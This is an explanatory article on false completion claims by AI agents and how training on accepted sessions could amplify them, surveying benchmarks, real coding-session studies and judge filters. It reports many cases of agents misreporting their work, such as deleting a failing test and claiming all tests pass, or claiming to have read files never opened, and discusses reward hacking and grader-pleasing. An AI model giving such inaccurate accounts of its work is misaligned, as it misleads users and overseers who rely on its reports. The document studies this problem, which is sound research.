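# How false claims of task success can grow when AI agents are trained on accepted sessions

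## Completion claims and the path from a deployed session to training data

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by using tools, for example to edit files or run commands. When it stops, it usually writes a message about what it has done, and that message is sometimes false. Companies that sell agents may train their next models on sessions with the current one. If they select sessions that look successful, and a session looks successful partly because the agent reported success, false reports enter the training data along with true ones, and the next model may make more false reports. Researchers have measured some parts of this loop. Other parts follow from arithmetic under stated assumptions, and some are still conjecture.

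Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to convert twenty tests from an old testing framework to a new one. The agent converts nineteen. The twentieth keeps failing after conversion, so the agent deletes it. It then runs the test suite, which now shows no failures, and writes that it has converted all the tests and that they pass. The developer reads the message and closes the window without replying.

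The company that runs the agent stores a trace of the session, which contains the user's messages and the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Some weeks later, an engineer assembles training data by keeping every trace in which the last test run was clean and the user did not complain. This trace meets both conditions, so it enters the training set as a success, including the deletion and the closing message. The next model learns from it how to finish this sort of job.

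A completion claim is the agent's statement that all or part of the task is done. The engineer's rule is an acceptance filter, which is any rule that decides which traces a developer keeps for training. Half of this filter is a shallow check, an automatic test that covers only part of what the task required. A clean run showed that the remaining tests passed, but nobody counted how many remained. The successor of the model that produced the accepted traces is the model trained in part on them.

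### What counts as a false report

An overclaim is a report of work or results that the trace or the state of the environment contradicts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly narrower definition, under which the contradicting evidence has to be in the agent's own context, the text available to the model. The paper's example is an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. Neither definition depends on the agent's intent or on how the work turned out. For example, an agent that opens forty of fifty files and reports reading all fifty has overclaimed, even if it correctly identifies the only bug in the project.

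A false success is a failed run that the agent reported as a success. If the agent reported the run as failed or incomplete, it is an honest failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, although the database has no record of either. An honest agent would say that it could not make the change, or pass the customer to a human. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a false success as two failures, first when a tool the agent needs breaks down and again when the agent reports success without evidence.

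Sorting real runs into these two groups requires some judgement. For the customer-service tasks, Advani searched the closing messages of 1,730 failed runs for phrases of completion ("successfully", "all set") and phrases of failure or handover ("I cannot", "transferred to a human"). About a fifth of the messages matched both lists or neither, and Advani labelled them ambiguous. Human readers agreed with the automatic labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200 messages from the other two groups. Runs in which the agent doesn't mention what it left undone are also hard to classify. Smyth and colleagues, who gave agents sets of files to review, distinguish between agents that admit they skipped some files, agents that don't mention it, and agents that explicitly claim to have read everything. They call the last two "misleading". A study's results can change a good deal depending on whether it counts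 omissions.

The false-success rate among failures, written q, is the share of failed runs that the agent reports as successes. Claim precision is the share of completion claims that are true. One can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and reports every success, but also reports 10 of its 20 failures as successes. Its q is 50% and its claim precision is 80 out of 90, or 89%. A stronger agent might fail only 4 of the 100 tasks and report 3 of those failures as successes. Its q would be 75% and its claim precision 96 out of 99, or 97%. Users of the stronger agent see fewer false claims, but they are less likely to be told when it fails.

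Amplification is a rise in q, from a model to its successor, caused by the choice of training traces. A rise with another cause does not count. In the example, q might have risen only because failure is hard to notice on the four remaining tasks.

Many false successes are premature claims, in which the agent stops early and says it is done. An agent can also stop early honestly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures as users experience them, classifies handing unfinished work back to the user as "premature termination", though an agent could do this openly. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a test in which agents build whole software repositories, uses the action that ends the run to separate early stops that claim completion from those that don't. If the agent calls the "finish" tool within 100 turns, the benchmark records an early termination. If the agent halts to wait for the user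 or runs out of time, neither of which is a claim of completion, it records a "non-finish".

Some false claims are honest mistakes. In some runs of *DevicesWorld*, a benchmark for agents that operate several devices at once, the agent pressed save or send and declared the task complete without checking the result. *DevicesWorld* (2026) attributes these claims to agents confusing an action they have issued, a screen that looks plausible, and a result that exists. An agent can also misread a specification and then write tests based on the same misreading, so its incorrect work passes.

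Other cases are harder to excuse. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build on their own earlier work, reports a run of Claude Fable 5.1 in which the agent's own type checker flagged 11 methods and the agent judged them acceptable. In a run of Qwen 3.8 Max, the agent reversed the arguments of an email command to match a test it had written itself, although the standard that gave the correct order was in its workspace. To be lying deliberately, a model would have to treat its claim as false while making it, and a trace is seldom enough to determine that. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, contains a typical case. A developer asked for an item-by-item check that a feature worked. The agent replied that 10 of 10 tasks were in place, and the developer's next message was an error about a missing database column. The analysis classifies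 this as inaccurate self-reporting with an undetermined cause.

A filter that checks only the agent's closing message treats an honest mistake and a lie about success alike. But a successor trained on traces in which the agent notes that a test is missing and then reports success may learn something different from one trained on traces in which the agent reports success without noticing.

A wrong answer is an error about the world, whereas a false completion claim is an error about the agent's own work. An agent that reads every log file and blames the wrong server has made no false statement about what it did. The two errors overlap if the task was to repair the fault and the agent says it is repaired when it is not. That run is a false success, even if the misdiagnosis was an honest mistake.

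### How a trace changes a model

The simplest way to train on a trace is to imitate it. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model so that each message and tool call in a kept trace becomes more probable, given everything that came before. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) represents the model as a policy π that assigns a probability π(aₜ | hₜ) to the action aₜ after the history hₜ. In this notation, imitation raises the sum of log π(aₜ | hₜ) over the steps of the trace. The closing message is one of those steps, and it counts toward the sum in the same way whether or not it is true.

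Rejection sampling adds a filter before fine-tuning. The model makes several attempts at each task, the filter discards those that look bad, and the developer fine-tunes on the rest. Expert iteration repeats this cycle, with each new model producing the attempts for the next round. A rejected trace has no effect on the model in any of these methods. If the filter catches a false claim, it removes the claim from the data but doesn't train the model to avoid making it. If the filter rejects an attempt that honestly reports failure, it also removes an example of how to report one.

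Other methods learn from both approved and disapproved examples. Direct preference optimisation, the best known, takes two responses to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Related methods need only single responses marked good or bad, as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If the developer in the opening example had noticed the missing test and pressed thumbs down, such training could have made the false report less likely.

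Reinforcement learning replaces the two labels with a numerical reward, and makes actions more or less probable depending on how the reward compares with a baseline. Li and colleagues describe two common versions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second network to predict the expected return, and compares the run with that prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model attempt the same task several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If three attempts out of four earn a reward of 1 and the fourth earns 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets a weight of about +0.58 and the failure gets about −1.73, so training pushes the model strongly away from the failed attempt.

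This method penalises the right attempts only if the reward is accurate. Suppose one of the three "successes" was a false report that the grader accepted, and the fourth attempt ended in an honest admission of failure. The false report then gets the same +0.58 as the real successes, and the honest one gets the −1.73.

The choice between discarding bad runs and penalising them can alone change a model's behaviour. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, found this when it trained its model Composer on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as negative examples.

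### What providers say about training on agent sessions

Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub, Google and Cursor all publish terms that allow them to train on at least some individual users' sessions with their agents, but generally not on business customers' sessions. The terms don't show how much each company uses this permission.

In August 2025, Anthropic let users of its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether to allow training on their chats and coding sessions. If they allow it, the company may keep new and resumed chats and sessions for five years instead of 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. The change covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when people use it from these accounts, but not commercial plans or the API, the interface through which other software calls the model. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) adds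 that the data includes the entire related conversation but excludes raw content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as Google Drive, unless that content is copied into the conversation. If the evidence against a false claim of success came through a connector, the training data might therefore include the claim without the evidence.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on individual users' content from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out. A separate setting controls training on full Codex environments. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. OpenAI does not train on business or API data by default.

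On 24 April 2026, GitHub moved to an opt-out policy for training on user data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of Copilot, its coding assistant. The Business and Enterprise plans are exempt. The data that GitHub may collect includes thumbs ratings and "outputs accepted or modified by you". The company had already trained on Microsoft employees' interactions, and it reports improvements that include higher acceptance rates. These rates measure how often users accept outputs, which is not quite the same as how often the outputs work.

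The additional terms for Antigravity, Google's agent-based coding tool, allow Google to use recorded "Interactions" to improve its products and machine learning technologies, unless the user changes a setting. In the Google developer forum thread *Antigravity data training opt out*, a user quotes a version of the terms under which Google does not collect prompts or responses from people who use Antigravity through Google Workspace or Google Cloud. The same user complains that the documentation for the "Enable Telemetry" setting is unclear about whether Google trains models on prompts and code.

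Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on prompts, editor actions and code when Privacy Mode is off, but does not train on customer data when it is on. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*.

These terms cover whose data a company may take and how users can refuse. They do not disclose how the company picks sessions from the pool, what it counts as a successful session, whether anyone compares the closing message with the tool results, or whether it drops unsuccessful sessions or uses them as negative examples. GitHub's list of collected data includes signals that would work well in an acceptance filter, but it doesn't show how GitHub selects sessions. Cursor has described parts of its reward in the post on Composer. For the other four, the terms don't show whether those companies use anything like the engineer's rule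 in the opening example.

### The links in the argument

For false claims to become more common from one model to the next in the way described here, four things have to be true:

1. Agents report some of their failed runs as successes. *Multi-step SWE*, for instance, found that agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 52% of failed steps.
2. The acceptance filter lets through a larger share of false successes than of honest failures. If it let through equal shares, false claims would still get into the data, but the balance between false and honest reports of failure would stay as it was.
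3. Training on the accepted traces transmits the habit, so that the successor reports more of its own failures as successes. This does not follow automatically, because the same traces also contain a great deal of competent and truthful work.
4. Nothing later removes the habit. Developers train models in several stages and test them before release, and a later stage with a stricter reward, or a release test that checks reports against traces, could undo what the accepted traces taught.

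## How often agents report work they have not done

Researchers have measured how often agents misreport their work, using both purpose-built tests and records of ordinary use. The rates range from 0.1% to about 80%. Much of that spread arises because researchers define a false report differently and calculate the rate over different sets of sessions, although the tasks also differ.

### A test with planted defects

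The most detailed test is OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues built to apply their definition of overclaiming. In each of its five scenarios, an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The tasks are to audit a billing service for security risks (100 files), review a company's cloud infrastructure (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), check a collection of mathematical proofs (240) and plan a software team's next round of work from its backlog (519). Even the largest folder fits in the context window of every proprietary model in the study, so a lack of room would not explain why one of those models skipped files.

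The researchers planted one to four defects in each scenario. In the infrastructure files, for example, one setting disables the response to a fraud-detection alarm. They tested twelve models. Eight were proprietary and ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four had openly available weights. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios involving code. That left 1,140 runs.

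A program works out from the tool results which files the agent opened. The standard is lenient, since a file counts as opened if even one line unique to it appears. If any file remains unopened, a judge model reads the agent's final message and decides whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it or claimed a complete review. To check the judge's consistency, the researchers had it classify every incomplete run eight more times. It gave the same answer all eight times in 91.1% of cases, and most of its disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a complete review or just not mentioned the gap.

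Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of these incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they did not mention the gap, so 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs and missed all three defects, but reported that it had read all 240 in full.

Agents sometimes leave out what they have not done without stating anything false. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. In other runs, agents described such gaps clearly. After reading 74 proofs line by line, Claude Opus 5 gave the number it had read in each folder and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder the main gap in its review.

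Every model gave misleading reports in more than half of its incomplete runs. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, with the four open-weight models between 65.0% and 85.1%. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models reported their incomplete reviews more honestly.

Runs that explicitly overclaimed also produced worse reviews. They missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The obvious reason is unread evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence for them, and 1.8% when they hadn't. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. Their users knew that the review was incomplete, but a grader that scored reviews only on the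 defects they found would have ranked these honest runs last.

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to agent work in general. They made the sets of files large and scattered the evidence because simpler sets did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it, although Opus 5 still had the lowest misleading rate. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and if they overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the measured rates are too low.

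### Real coding sessions

Measured rates are lower in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for "overselling" in two collections of sessions: SWE-chat, a public dataset from developers who chose to log their work with coding agents, and the internal sessions of Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. An agent oversells when its messages, read alone, would lead a user to think the work is better, more complete or better tested than the evidence in the trace supports. A judge model checked each session against this definition.

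One session closely matches the earlier example of the deleted test. The agent noted the removal in its private reasoning but wrote "Integration Tests Converted ✅" in its summary to the user.

The headline figures in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* cover only severe cases, where the agent's conduct was flagrant, such as fabricating test results, or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Each severe verdict also had to hold up against counterarguments generated by a second model. Agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. The full results give rates of 34.7% and 5.7% for overselling of any kind.

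The same judge applied the same rule to both collections, so the gap between them probably comes from differences in the sessions' users, tasks and models. Zhang warns that comparisons between models are unreliable. On SWE-chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 oversold in 62.2% of sessions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 17.4%, but these rates are based on 37 and 46 sessions, and people give different models different work. The judge also had trouble detecting lies by omission, because finding what an agent left out means checking the whole trace.

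In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used SWE-chat to find out what the false reports are about. They started from the cases of inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* and kept those in which a user challenged a claim that the agent then admitted was wrong or unsupported. They sorted the resulting 339 claims, whose faults they could identify from the records, into four categories and eleven subtypes. Some claims fit more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

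| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes, with number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Work incomplete (110); fails under a promised condition (71); partial result offered as proof that something works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantity (11); wrong account of an action (13); wrong result of a check (21) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported cause (25); incorrect rule about how something works (17) |
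| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source (3); wrong object (13); wrong version (12) |

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. In one session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it.

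These 339 claims all come from cases in which a user noticed something wrong, so they can't show how common false reports are. For that, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions, took one work report from each, and compared the 435 reports with the records that preceded them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%, and three or more in 57. They did not count a claim as unfaithful if the records could not settle whether it was true, so the sample may contain more false claims than they found. They describe the 37.24% figure as a result for their sample, not an estimate for the whole dataset. SWE-chat may also miss some failures, because developers who abandon a session's output may never save its log.

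The result is close to the 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions in which Zhang's judge found overselling, but the two measurements differ. The judge could flag any message in a session, whereas the human annotators read one report. The annotators also counted errors that don't necessarily make the work look better, such as a wrong explanation of how a tool behaves. Still, the judge and the annotators, using quite different methods, each found a false or unsupported claim in about a third of what they examined.

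### Why the figures run from 0.1% to 80%

The table compares the main results. The 55% is the OverclaimBench result recalculated over all runs, including those in which the agent touched every file.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Transluce sessions | Severe overselling | 3,627 sessions | 0.1% |
| Zhang, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | 4,788 sessions | 1.8% |
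| Zhang, Transluce sessions | Any overselling | 3,627 sessions | 5.7% |
| Zhang, SWE-chat | Any overselling | 4,788 sessions | 34.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, SWE-chat | At least one unfaithful claim | 435 reports | 37.2% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Explicit claim of a complete review | 774 incomplete runs | 52.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Explicit claim or omission | 1,140 runs | 55% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Explicit claim or omission | 774 incomplete runs | 80.4% |

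A large part of the range comes just from whether the rate includes only severe cases. On SWE-chat, including less severe cases raises the rate from 1.8% to 34.7%, with the same agents, tasks and judge.

Whether the rate is measured over all runs or only failed runs matters as much. Suppose an agent misreports 80% of its failures. If it fails at 68 tasks out of 100, about what happened in OverclaimBench, 54 of its 100 reports will be misleading. If it works on easier tasks and fails at only 5 out of 100, just 4 reports will be misleading, even though the agent is no more honest about failure. An agent with a low rate per session in ordinary use can therefore still misreport most of its failures.

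In another experiment by Smyth and colleagues, the two rates moved in opposite directions. Six Claude and GPT models ran the same scenarios twice, once told to hand parts of the work to subagents (further agents working under the main one) and once told not to. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, mostly because fewer reviews were incomplete and not because agents reported more honestly. The rise in the misleading share of incomplete reviews came entirely from omissions, as explicit false claims became somewhat less common among them.

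For the training loop, the most important rate is q, the rate per failed run, because it may rise from one model to the next. A successor trained on accepted traces learns, among other things, how to end a session that has gone badly. The rate per session is also useful because it shows how many false reports could enter the training data. The severity of a false report matters a great deal to users but much less to the training loop, because imitation makes a false "all tests pass" more probable whether the code handles a bank's payments or sets the colour of a button.

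Neither study of real sessions measures q. Both count false claims without first establishing which tasks failed, and a session can count as overselling even if the agent did everything the user asked and exaggerated one minor test. OverclaimBench comes closer, but an agent may skip a file and still find every defect, so an incomplete review is not always a failed one. Its tasks also make it unusually easy to leave something out without anyone noticing. Better estimates of q come from tests that check the final state of the task, such as *Multi-step SWE* and the customer-service benchmarks that Advani analysed. No one has published such an estimate for a representative sample of deployed sessions, which are what a developer would train on.

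### Where the habit might come from

The most common explanation is that training rewards success that graders can see. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), reasoning models, including the company's own, "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task" because this can earn a high reward in training. Smyth and colleagues, citing OpenAI's technical documentation for GPT-5, report that graders had rewarded o3, an earlier reasoning model, for attempts that merely looked successful.

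To test for this kind of behaviour, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images. o3 answered confidently in 86.7% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the company found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, because they cover more than completion claims and most people don't use ChatGPT for long tasks. OpenAI knows how it graded o3, which gives its explanation some weight, but the announcement describes no experiment that changed only the grader and measured the effect on false claims.

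Later results also suggest that the problem is hard to remove. OpenAI had started rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks before GPT-5.6, yet in OverclaimBench the three GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Perhaps that training did not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious.

Smyth and colleagues consider two ways training could produce the habit. One is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies its trainers' measure without doing what they wanted. Here a grader can't tell a finished job from a convincing report of one, so it rewards false reports and may penalise honest ones, as in the earlier example of four attempts at one task.

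The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the model learns the wrong lesson from it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a well-known example. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Completion claims could work the same way. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, graders never reward a false report, but "finish the job and say so" and "say that the job is finished" get the same reward. The difference would appear only after release, when a user asks for something long and tedious.

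Ryan Greenblatt describes the behaviour more broadly in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research based mainly on using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt calls it "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general tendency to make work look good, even at the expense of other aims. In one case, Opus 4.5 had to reproduce a research paper's results and run some further tests. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so, and these tended to be the harder ones, where a failure would have been obvious. But when Greenblatt asked such agents directly whether they had completed the instructions, they typically said at once that they had not.

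Greenblatt doubts that the models are pursuing a single coherent goal or deliberately sabotaging the work. He attributes the behaviour to a mixture of habits that did well in training, mainly because tasks that are hard to check were graded poorly. This explanation is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralisation, although Greenblatt is describing a general disposition, and specification gaming is one way training might produce it. The evidence is one researcher's experience, and Greenblatt notes that running agents for long periods on very hard, unusual tasks probably makes the problem more common and more visible. He gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but predicts that something similar will persist on work that even experts find difficult to judge.

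Some false claims may simply come from misreading. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof and asked it to sign off on it. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected to see. If so, it misreported its checking because it never noticed the difference, and a better grader might have taught it to read more carefully without affecting its honesty.

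### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct evidence is in the developers' own training records. Developers could compare reports with traces in a sample of old training runs, as Smyth and colleagues did with their file reviews. If highly rewarded runs contain many false completion claims, the models had ample opportunity to learn specification gaming. If such claims are almost absent from those runs but common after release, goal misgeneralisation becomes a much more likely explanation.

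A controlled experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could train one copy of a model on hard tasks with a grader that sometimes accepts false reports, and another on tasks it can always finish, with a grader that makes no mistakes. They would then give both copies long, tedious work. If only the first copy claimed work it had not done, bad grading would be the likely cause. If both did, accurate grading would not be enough to prevent false claims, and training would also need tasks that the model can't or won't finish, with a reward for reporting that it didn't finish them.

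Højmark and colleagues developed a method that could test whether a model makes false claims because it expects a grader to like them. They give copies of a model opposite beliefs about what graders reward, and measure how far each copy's behaviour shifts towards what it believes the grader prefers. If a model overclaims to please graders, it should do so less once it believes that they prefer honest admissions, whereas a model that has simply learned to end every task with "done" should hardly change.

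Results so far show that training can make models more sensitive to graders. In its study with OpenAI, Apollo Research reports a sensitivity of 24% for an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) and 40% for a later one. When the researchers deliberately trained another model to exploit flaws in its rewards, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33% to 86%. Separately, OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their tasks were rewarded and graded as capabilities training continued. These findings make it more plausible that models overclaim to please graders, but they concern sensitivity to grading in general, not completion claims specifically.

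*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, compares neutral conditions with ones that add an incentive to deceive. Agents deceived more often with the incentive in all three kinds of task (tool use, coding and multi-step work). In one cybersecurity case, an agent recognised that its actions conflicted with what it was supposed to report, but still reported that it had finished revoking a set of credentials. Inattention alone can't explain this. However, the comparison doesn't show how the agent acquired the tendency, since a model could respond to pressure this way after either kind of training.

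Greenblatt's account predicts that, if apparent-success-seeking is a general disposition, a model that oversells its code should also tend to oversell its research and file reviews, especially where its work is hardest to check. Researchers could test this by giving several models equally difficult tasks in different fields and varying only how easily a grader could verify the results. Asking each agent afterwards whether it had finished, as Greenblatt did, would help separate the claims it could have corrected from those it made by mistake.

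Whether false reports come from specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation affects what training on deployed sessions might do. If the cause is specification gaming, earlier graders have already rewarded false reports, and an acceptance filter that passes convincing reports of unfinished work would reinforce them further. If the cause is goal misgeneralisation, the original training did not reward false reports, but training on accepted sessions would start to. Those sessions include long, tedious tasks that the original training lacked, and some end in a false claim that the filter has marked as a success.

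## How false reports pass automated filters

An acceptance filter raises q in the training data if it accepts false successes at a higher rate than honest failures. That depends partly on whether the filter relies on the agent's own status report, a language model's judgement of the trace, or a program that checks part of the result.

### The agent's own status report

The simplest filter keeps a session if the agent reports success, either in its closing message or in a machine-readable status field. It therefore keeps every false report of success and rejects every honest report of failure.

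Advani measured how many failures would get through such a filter on two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents do customer-service work, and a program compares the final state of the database with the one the task required. Out of 9,876 runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed. False successes made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail. Another 17% and 24% had ambiguous closing messages, so the true shares could be as high as 62% and 71%. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, whose private reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

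In telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated user in these tasks can also check the state, so when an agent wrongly claims a repair, the user may reply that the fault is still there. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only tau2-bench domain of this kind and it differs from the others in more than one way.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, gives coding agents tasks in simulated shopping, payment and email apps. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database field, and separate tests check its work. The runs come from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. In two of the four designs, agents wrote "success" all 2,602 times they finished. In the other two, agents claimed success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs where they reported an outcome.

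If every finished run contains "success" in a field, that field carries no information about whether the finished work is correct. If 100 runs finish and 30 are correct, the filter keeps all 100, and the share of correct runs stays at 30%. The filter does remove runs that stopped midway and left the field blank. A developer might therefore see the kept runs do better than the full set and wrongly conclude that the agent can assess its own work.

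The field was not much better in the two designs whose agents sometimes wrote "fail". Those agents wrote "success" 2,014 times, and only 29% of those claims were true. A filter that accepted sessions marked "success" would have kept all 1,425 false successes and discarded all 454 honest failures.

Filtering on status reports can also discard real successes. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) tested models as household robots in a simulator that did not tell them whether their actions had worked. Each model had to end an episode with a report, which a program compared with the hidden state of the house. InternVL3.5-38B achieved the required state in 39.9% of episodes but achieved and correctly reported it in only 17.4%, often because it ran out of steps before reporting. Doubao-Seed-1.8 achieved it in 40.4% and also reported it correctly in 37.1%. A filter that kept only episodes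 with correct reports would discard more than half of InternVL's successes and about 8% of Doubao's.

### Language models as judges

A language model that judges the trace can at least reach a different verdict from the agent's. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges on 295 tau2-bench runs. Some prompts showed the whole trace, while others hid the closing message or everything the agent had written. Others supplied a checklist or asked the judge to go through the trace turn by turn. Three of the five judges also received the task's specification, including the actions a correct run would contain.

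Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message hidden. The same model scored 0.63 with the specification.

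The comparison between false successes and honest failures matters more for the training loop. When judges tried to separate these two groups, their AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30. This means the judge rated the false success as more complete than the honest failure in at least 70% of pairs, although both runs had failed. This is direct evidence that a filter can favour false reports over honest ones.

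Confident wording seems to help false reports pass. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with assertive closing language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs that admitted failure. The runs may also have differed in other ways, so Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of some honest failures as confident reports of success, without changing the tool calls. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 such runs. Wording alone can therefore mislead a judge, but it did so in only about a quarter of these cases.

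On AppWorld, an AUROC near 0.5 does not show that a judge is poor, because all 200 test runs had failed, half as false successes and half as honest failures. A perfect judge would mark every run as incomplete and score about 0.5. The best judge scored 0.54. Scores well below 0.5 are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37 when it saw only the agent's calls to the apps, and 0.27 when it also had the task and a reminder that reading data cannot complete a task that requires a change. It usually rated false successes as more complete than honest failures, even though there was no closing message to influence it. Advani attributes this to judges treating long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of success.

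A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is shown. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge shown only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, but it necessarily flagged the matching correct runs equally often because their requests and replies were identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Real traces are probably much harder to check, because the support desk is scripted and each faulty run contains only one fault.

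*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes three common reasons why judges accept failed runs on phones: the final screen resembles the right one, the agent completed only part of the task, or the judge overlooked a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest". The benchmark also tested whether judges are more lenient towards agents from their own model family, since a company might well use its own model to judge its agent. With the simplest judging method, GPT-5-mini accepted 37.5% of failures by its own family and 10.7% of other agents' failures. Those runs were also harder for other judges, which explains some of the gap, but an 11-point difference remained after adjusting for this. Across all six judging methods, the adjusted difference was small and uncertain, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B was less lenient towards its own family.

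### Simple text classifiers

Advani also trained much simpler detectors. The main ones count words and two-word phrases, give more weight to rarer terms, and learn which terms distinguish false successes. On tau2-bench tasks absent from the training data, one of these detectors reached an AUROC of 0.83. On AppWorld, a detector that read only the sequence of app calls reached 0.95. False successes often contain many calls that read data and few that change anything, and the detector learned this pattern.

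The tau2-bench detector seems to learn more than the labelling rule. Advani's labels depend on phrases in the closing messages, so a detector might score well by learning those phrases alone. But removing the 30 most important words and phrases lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939, and a detector trained on everything except the closing message still reached 0.924.

These controls make it unlikely that the detector only repeats the labels, but they do not show how well it works on new tasks. The masking test used a random split, where the same tasks can appear in both the training and test data, and the detector scores 0.94 on such a split instead of 0.83. AppWorld avoids the vocabulary problem completely because its labels come from the status field and the tests. However, its detector separates false successes from honest failures, while a developer filtering apparent successes needs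 to separate false successes from real ones.

The tau2-bench detector does make that distinction. Using it to discard the most suspicious 10% of runs would remove 72% of the false successes, but about half of the discarded runs would be real successes. In the test data, this would reduce the share of false successes from about 7% to about 2%. The detector would need new examples for each kind of work, since its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

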